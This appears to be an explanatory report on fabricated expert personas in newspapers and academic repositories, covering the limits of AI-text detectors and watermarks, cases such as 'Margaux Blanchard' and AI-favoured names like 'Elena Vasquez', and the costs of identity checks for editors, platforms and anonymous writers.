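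Most AI text has no watermark that an editor can check, so some editors use text detectors instead. A detector is a model trained on examples of human and AI writing, and it makes a statistical estimate of whether a new text's style is closer to one or the other. It needs no cooperation from the company whose model generated the text, but it can mistake a human author who writes like a chatbot for an AI.

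*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes the largest test of an AI-text detector on the press. The researchers ran a detector called Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. It flagged about 9 per cent as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at smaller, local outlets. The researchers also checked 45,000 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, which were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as news articles from the same papers.

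Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by real, prominent public figures. When the researchers examined 200 flagged articles by hand, 96.5 per cent of the authors and 94 per cent of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI. Editors have good reasons to care about this, including that flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims. But because real people also publish AI text without disclosing it, AI text is a poor sign that an author is invented.

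Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor way to find invented authors. Suppose a group of newspapers receives 10,000 opinion pieces. Real authors wrote 8,990 of them without AI and 1,000 with it, which is close to the study's 9 per cent. The other 10 were written with AI under the names of invented authors. The detector would flag 1,010 pieces, and only 10 of those, or about 1 per cent, would have an invented author.

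The flag raises the chance that an author is invented from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, but an editor who rejected every flagged piece would turn away about 100 real authors for each invented one. The detector's accuracy has little effect on this result. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unaided pieces, it would flag about 90 more, and the share with invented authors would fall from 1 per cent to 0.9. The number of real authors who use AI matters much more. If 5,000 of them did, only 10 of 5,010 flagged pieces, or 0.2 per cent, would have an invented author.

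The detector would also miss invented authors whose operators don't use AI. As far as anyone knows, a person wrote all of the Alice Donovan articles that CounterPunch published, so the detector would not have flagged them.

### Marks in the documented cases

No provenance mark is known to have helped expose a documented expert persona. In the 15 cases from company threat reports, no published account credits Content Credentials or an invisible watermark with revealing that the expert was false. The known leads came from other companies, outside researchers, social media posts and suspicious accounts. The companies haven't said how they first noticed nine of the operations, so a mark may have played an undisclosed part.

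Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* comes closest to an exception. It lists "watermarked AI-generated profile pictures" among the signs of poor workmanship in influence operations, along with bad grammar and stiff video presenters. Graphika doesn't credit the watermarks with exposing an invented expert.

OpenAI exposed Godsin through library and research records. He might have been a good test of watermarking, because the user behind him worked with images from Gemini, and Google adds its SynthID watermark to images from its AI tools. But a SynthID check would have found nothing in his portrait, which was taken from a real student.

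The same applies to the articles the Burke Institute copied from real scholars, the photographs the Pakistani military's media wing stole for many of its invented journalists, and the work real researchers did for the Social Research Center. In each case the operator attached a false name or owner to genuine material, and a mark for AI content cannot detect that.

AI wrote or edited text in most of the 15 cases, but marks are weakest in text. An article pasted into an email to an editor loses any attached record of how it was made. A watermark in the words might survive the pasting, but the editor would need the detector from the company whose AI was used, and the result would not distinguish Hoskins from the columnists who had used AI without saying so.

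The Burke Institute's Instagram analysts are the best case for marking, since AI made both their faces and their videos. A watermark could have prompted Instagram to look at the accounts earlier, and it could do the same for the next such network. But the operators would have to choose a generator that adds one, and Instagram, which labelled one in seven of Indicator's AI images, would have to check for it.

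### Protecting real professors

Supporters of marking can fairly reply that its main purpose is to protect real experts, not to expose invented ones. Someone who clones a professor's voice relies on viewers being unable to tell a real recording from a fake, and both kinds of mark address that problem directly. A watermark in the cloned voice would let a fact-checker confirm the forgery in minutes, whereas confirming the fake of the historian Ronald Hutton took an analysis by his university.

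Content Credentials could also help by marking genuine recordings. If a university signed all its recordings, anyone could compare a suspicious clip with the signed original and see when the university had made it. This would be particularly useful against Operation Overload's forged videos, because they open with real footage.

If a viewer can't find the original video, how strongly missing credentials suggest a fake depends on how many genuine videos have them. Suppose 5 per cent of genuine lecture videos have credentials and no fakes do. Credentials are then missing from every fake and from 95 per cent of genuine videos, so their absence is only 1.05 times as likely for a fake, and the viewer learns almost nothing from it. If 95 per cent of genuine videos had credentials, their absence would be 20 times as likely for a fake, and the viewer would have good reason to be suspicious. A single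 university can create those conditions for its own staff by signing all its videos and saying so publicly. Platforms would also have to keep the credentials when people share the videos, because otherwise the university's genuine clips would lack them too.

The argument for marking is convincing for impersonated experts, and it justifies the cost of marking even though marking has exposed no known persona. Marking does not help against invented analysts. If content credentials become common, the operators behind one could even benefit, since a registered institute with a real camera could presumably sign its videos as easily as a university can.

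## Checking that an expert exists

Only by asking could the Florida weekly have learned that "Ervin B. Hoskins" didn't exist, because no mark on a file would have shown it. Editors, producers, preprint servers, professional networks and official bodies all decide which strangers to accept as experts. Often they don't check whether the person exists, but check something else, such as whether an email address works.

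| Who admits the expert | Usual check | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or magazine editor | Past articles and an online profile, sometimes a call or payment details | Minutes per writer |
| Service that finds experts for reporters | Staff vetting and automatic flags | Salaries, and perhaps some honest people turned away |
| Broadcaster's producer | A phone or video conversation | A call the producer would probably make anyway |
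| Preprint server | Anything from almost nothing to a recommendation by an established author | Newcomers have to find someone to vouch for them |
| Professional or social network | An identity document, a work email address or an employer's word | The member's privacy |
| Conference or official body | A profile, or the accreditation of the speaker's organisation | Little, if nobody repeats the check |

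### The freelancer at Wired

In 2025, at least six publications, including Wired, Business Insider and Index on Censorship, published articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance journalist who apparently never existed. Most of the articles quoted named people whom the trade magazine Press Gazette couldn't trace (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*).

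Wired's first-time contributors should normally get a full fact-check and an edit by a senior editor, but Blanchard's feature about weddings in online games got neither, according to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. The problem surfaced when she couldn't give the accounts system enough information to pay her. A suspicious editor then ran the story through two AI-text detectors, and both rated it likely human. Wired concluded that the story was a fabrication only after looking more closely at its details and exchanging more emails with the writer. It withdrew the piece about two weeks after publication.

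Other editors caught Blanchard with a question or a search. Jacob Furedi, who runs the magazine Dispatch, received a pitch about "Gravemont", a former mining town in Colorado that supposedly trained death investigators. He couldn't find the town, so he asked to see the public records requests she claimed to have made, and she ignored the question. An editor at another magazine made up a person as an example of the kind of source a good pitch would include, and Blanchard promised to interview that person. A third editor asked for past work, and she sent two scholarly papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names. He discovered this by searching for the titles. He admitted that he might have believed her if he had first seen her articles in well-known publications.

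These checks work best on reporting, but most expert personas write opinion. Furedi thought Blanchard could have got away with an opinion piece for a politics site, but said of her reporting pitch, "You can't make up a place." A column about the war with Iran has no interviewees to ring or town to look up. Payment checks don't help either if the author doesn't want to be paid. CounterPunch never paid "Alice Donovan", so its accounts department never had to ask who she was. An editor could close that gap with little effort by asking unpaid contributors for the same details as paid ones.

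Payment details don't prove that an expert is who they claim to be. Steve Dinneen, who edits City AM's magazine, interviewed a supposed American writer called "Joseph Wales" on a video call and learned that he was a man in Nairobi. Other clients had already paid the man under the false name (Tobitt, 2025, *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard*).

Whoever wrote as Blanchard probably wanted money, since Wired's fees for long reported features start at around $2,500. Nobody has shown a link to a state. A hoaxer using the name Andrew Frelon claimed responsibility, but he tagged his confession "satire" and "fiction". Business Insider later pulled more than 40 essays, according to Techdirt's *Business Insider Pulls 40+ Essays After Getting Conned By AI-Using Scammers*, so Blanchard was probably not the only false author it had published.

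### A year later, at Science

Editors had plenty of warning after the Blanchard case, but Science magazine still published an article by an impostor in June 2026. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) describes how somebody used the name of Caroline Williams, an established British freelance writer, and claimed her past articles as their own. Science's editors and the people interviewed for the piece had dealt with the impostor only by email. The magazine removed the article three months later.

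Because the article was accurate, a full fact-check, which Wired regretted not doing, could have approved every sentence without revealing that the author was somebody else. The deception came to light because editors at several magazines wrote to the real Williams, who posted a warning on LinkedIn that an editor at Science eventually saw. A freelancer who is entirely invented has no real namesake to give such a warning.

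The science magazine Undark used a better method. When its editors doubted another writer, they pushed hard for a video meeting, settled for a voice call, and found that she didn't know the material in her own pitch.

### Experts who answer any question

Reporters in a hurry often get quotes from press releases, or from services that pass their questions to experts. In January 2026 Press Gazette named more than 50 apparently non-existent experts who had featured over 1,000 times in the British press (Waugh, *Named*, 2026). They included a psychiatrist who supposedly worked for a sex toy shop. The usual aim was to get links from newspaper sites, which raise a shop's Google ranking. Nobody has shown that a state was involved.

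Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, looked at 250 articles that quoted experts in five British newspapers. In 24 of them, nearly one in ten, the expert didn't exist, couldn't be traced or had no name. Press Gazette had picked the papers because of their record, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower. If checking an expert takes ten minutes, checking all 250 articles would have taken about 42 hours, or less than two hours for each doubtful expert found. That seems like little time, but a reporter who checks may lose the story to one who doesn't.

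The services that supply experts have more reason to check them, since reporters will leave if the experts are fake. Pressflow rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge. Qwoted, an American service, blocks about 50 clients from signing up and handles more than 15 violations a day, Waugh (2026) reports in *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content*. The violations range from invented people to real ones who paste in AI answers. Qwoted banned the account of "James Allen", presented as a finance expert, who failed its verification and whose existence Press Gazette couldn't confirm. By then, outlets including CBS News and the New York Post had featured him dozens of times. Neither service can say how many false experts it has let through.

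Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, has introduced stricter rules and a directory of trusted public relations agencies. It says that many of the examples Press Gazette found date from before the change. This is the best evidence that newspapers have improved, but it comes from the company itself. Reach also says that agencies it used to trust have sent it fake quotes, so it will need to keep removing unreliable agencies from the directory.

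Elsewhere, Press Gazette reported in September 2026 that an art therapist whom Vice and Forbes had quoted was AI-generated (Waugh's *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*). The same month, it raised doubts about four more finance writers whose publishers could not verify that they existed. Hacker Noon and Information Age removed the writers' articles, according to Waugh's *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*.

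Investigators can also wrongly doubt a real expert. Press Gazette listed a dating site's spokeswoman as questionable, partly because a newspaper had illustrated her quotes with a photograph of a porn actress. Press Gazette removed her from the list after the company said it had never supplied the photograph and described her 14 years in the business.

These checks only help if the editor wants to know whether the expert exists. A company run by three Australian brothers bought dozens of real news publications and filled them with articles by more than 50 author personas. It later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people", according to Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (2026).

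### Interviews and invitations

Broadcasters have a check that opinion pages lack because their guests have to talk, but a conversation shows only that someone is there and knows the subject. In 2025 Rolling Stone interviewed "Andrew Frelon" by phone as the spokesman for an AI-generated band, The Velvet Sundown, with which he had no connection. The Canadian broadcaster CBC checked him with screenshots and a video chat, and later found that his name was a pseudonym. Talking to him showed that a real man ran the account, but a reporter had to contact the band some other way to learn whether he spoke for it.

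When a producer books an analyst from an unfamiliar institute, the sensible step is to call someone other than the analyst or the institute, such as the university that supposedly awarded the analyst's doctorate. Broadcasters don't seem to publish figures on guests they have turned away, so it isn't clear how many make this check.

Official bodies often check an organisation but let it name its own speakers. In the Indian Chronicles case, a one-minute search for Louis Sohn's obituary would have shown that he was dead.

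Academic conferences have a similar problem because organisers recruit reviewers by the hundred and know them mostly through online profiles. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) recommends scrutinising profiles created shortly before a deadline, having a third party confirm who owns an email address, and linking profiles to verified publication histories.

### Papers by authors who don't exist

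Preprint servers, which are academic hosting platforms like those where the Burke Institute's operators tried to plant papers, vary widely in how strictly they check authors. arXiv, a large server for physics and computer science, requires new authors from institutions it hasn't verified to find a published arXiv author who will vouch for them, while other servers require much less.

Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a network of fake authors by checking who had cited her. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that one of the papers was a reworded copy of her own, posted on the server SSRN under the names of six people who don't exist. Her co-author Grischa Liebel then examined 15 fakes on SSRN that cited the same researcher's work. He searched for technical terms that a language model would be unlikely to change, and quickly found the originals.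 SSRN has removed all 15. The papers seem designed to inflate citation counts, but nobody knows who posted them. Two researchers who gained citations deny any involvement and have asked for the papers to be removed.

A much larger set turned up because language models tend to reuse certain names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models from three companies to invent experts, with 30 prompts for each version. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, produced "Elena Vasquez" in two thirds of its answers. Asked for two experts, it paired her with "Marcus Chen" in about seven of the 30. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to produce "Aris Thorne", often with "Lena Petrova", while OpenAI's models tended to produce "Elara Voss", with no regular partner.

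The researchers then searched online for the names Vasquez and Chen together and found them in hundreds of documents, as clinicians, professors and the resident experts of a once genuine Spanish-language website about volcanoes. Because the researchers searched for both names together, the count doesn't show how common the pair is.

The evidence from Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, is stronger because the search was for two non-existent journals, not for any author. It found 1,655 papers, and the most frequent author was "Elena Vasquez", with 77. Most of the papers carried dates between 2020 and 2023, but timestamps from the registry that issues their permanent identifiers show that 99 per cent of the registrations were made in March and April 2026.

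A single name common in AI output is weak evidence that a staff page is fake, since real people are called Elena Vasquez, but two such names together are much stronger evidence. Suppose one genuine institute in 1,000 employs an Elena Vasquez and one in 500 employs a Marcus Chen. If the two are unrelated, only one institute in 500,000 would employ both, so an editor who finds them on the same staff page has good reason to phone the institute. The names also change between model versions, which gives a rough idea of when somebody generated the page.

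The timestamps are even more useful, because they don't depend on the author's name. A paper dated 2021 is suspicious if its identifier dates from 2026 and its journal appears in no registry. An academic search engine could filter out such papers automatically. Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 papers by May 2026.

Checking for these patterns catches people who accept whatever name the model offers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 no longer produced the pair, and none of the seven journalists in "Bogus Bylines" has a name on the study's list. The study doesn't connect any of the Zenodo papers to a state, and a state would presumably choose a name more carefully if it meant to use it for a year.

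### What an ORCID record proves

Researchers can register for an ORCID iD, a permanent number that links a person to their publications and jobs whatever name they use. ORCID had issued more than 25 million by 2025, according to *AICID* (2026). *Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that researchers add some of the entries in a record themselves, and member organisations such as universities add others. If "Dr Manuel Godsin" had added a doctorate to his own record, that would have been no evidence that he held one, but an entry added by the University of Bergen would have been almost as good as checking with its registrar.

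Fraudsters who sell authorship of papers have misused ORCID iDs, but each iD's registration date is easy to see. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) suggests treating a group of new records with little history as a warning. New doctoral students also have new records, so a new record is only a reason to look further.

A university email address is a decent check, but it isn't enough on its own. Brzozowski and Chung found a ResearchGate profile, verified through an institutional address, that listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refineries to farming and had no citations. Several of the co-authors had names that AI models often generate.

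Most journals do little to check an author's identity. In March 2025 STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, proposed a framework for verifying researchers through university logins and ORCID entries made by trusted organisations. A year later, The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reported that relatively little had changed and most editorial systems still accepted a personal email address as proof of identity.

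### Badges and locations

Social networks check identity for far more people than any editor does. LinkedIn offers badges to members who confirm their identity or workplace, but no published test seems to show how many false experts this has stopped. An unverified profile may not be enough to confirm that an expert exists. Press Gazette could find no profile for Blanchard, while "Sadie Ann Williamson", one of the four finance writers, had one and still couldn't be verified.

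Bluesky lets selected organisations verify their own people, so The New York Times can give its journalists badges. This works well because the newspaper knows whom it employs. Impersonation is common enough to justify the badges, since one researcher found in late 2024 that 44 of Bluesky's 100 most-followed accounts had a lookalike account. But *Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026) points out that a badge only shows that an account belongs to its owner. It doesn't show whether the owner has expertise in a subject such as Moldova.

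A verified badge on X is much weaker evidence of a real person than it used to be, because X now sells badges to anyone who pays. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found that, in data from before 2022, verified status was one of the stronger signs that an account wasn't a bot.

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region from which each account seems to operate. In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's data contradicted half of them. Compared with the accounts whose claims matched, the contradicted ones cut their posting by 13.1 per cent over the next 14 weeks. The drop was 29.2 per cent for accounts in Africa, 24.4 per cent for those in Asia, and close to zero for those in Europe,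 where the account is more likely to belong to an American living abroad.

Each post by an account whose claimed location was contradicted got about as many replies and reposts as before, probably because the location appears on the profile page, which most people never open. The accounts looked at least as much like scammers as propagandists, since they posted more about cryptocurrency and showed no particular political leaning. When X launched the feature, Fortune (2025) found no evidence tying the newly exposed accounts to foreign states.

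An editor can check an expert's identity more easily than a reader scrolling past, because the editor has one name to check and a reason to open the profile. Location data on Hoskins's accounts pointed to Iran, which is hard to reconcile with an American freelancer. Such a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a persona is fake, since travel, VPNs and errors can also cause one. Emerson Brooking of the Digital Forensic Research Lab told Michigan Public (2025) that he worried about people "drawing sweeping conclusions" from X's labels.

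### Who pays for stricter checks

Every check so far is easier to pass for someone with a university, a newspaper or a well-known friend. arXiv's rule favours people who already know an arXiv author. Bluesky gives a badge to an applicant without an affiliation only if they are notable in their field and region. Brendan Maher, features editor of Nature, told Columbia Journalism Review, "I have to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me." Dinneen said fake pitches push him back towards writers he already trusts, and losing new voices will eventually become a problem. In 2020 the opinion editor of the Times of Israel had the same fear after publishing "Oliver Taylor".

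Some people have good reason to be untraceable. A dissident who writes from Tehran under a pseudonym would look a lot like an invented analyst on most of these checks, because she has no verifiable employer, uses a VPN and won't give her real name to a stranger. X lets users show a region instead of a country, which helps a little. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, showing users' locations also increased replies that insulted people for their region, according to research cited by Chuai and colleagues.

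Anonymity is also getting harder to keep, even when platforms don't check identities. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how a reporter at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo got two weeks of phone location data free from a broker and could identify individuals in it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a plausible attack that uses a person's LinkedIn profile to search for their pseudonymous account among about 89,000 others. A platform that collects identity documents to stop fake experts creates another record that a hostile government could demand or steal.

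The best compromise is probably for an editor to know who a writer is without telling the readers. A newspaper can print a pseudonym, tell readers it is one, and say that the editor has confirmed the person's identity and experience. If even that is too dangerous, someone the editor already trusts, such as a colleague in exile or a press freedom group, can vouch for the writer. STM's framework likewise asks publishers to offer other ways to verify identity, so that researchers without the usual logins aren't shut out. These checks take longer than looking for a badge, and they only work if the editor can keep what they learn about the writer secret.

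An editor can also limit the check to what the article relies on. If an article uses its author's doctorate to support a claim about sanctions, the editor should confirm the doctorate or cut it from the byline. Hoskins had no title to confirm, but his column relied on his being an American worried about his own country's war, so an editor should have asked him about that.
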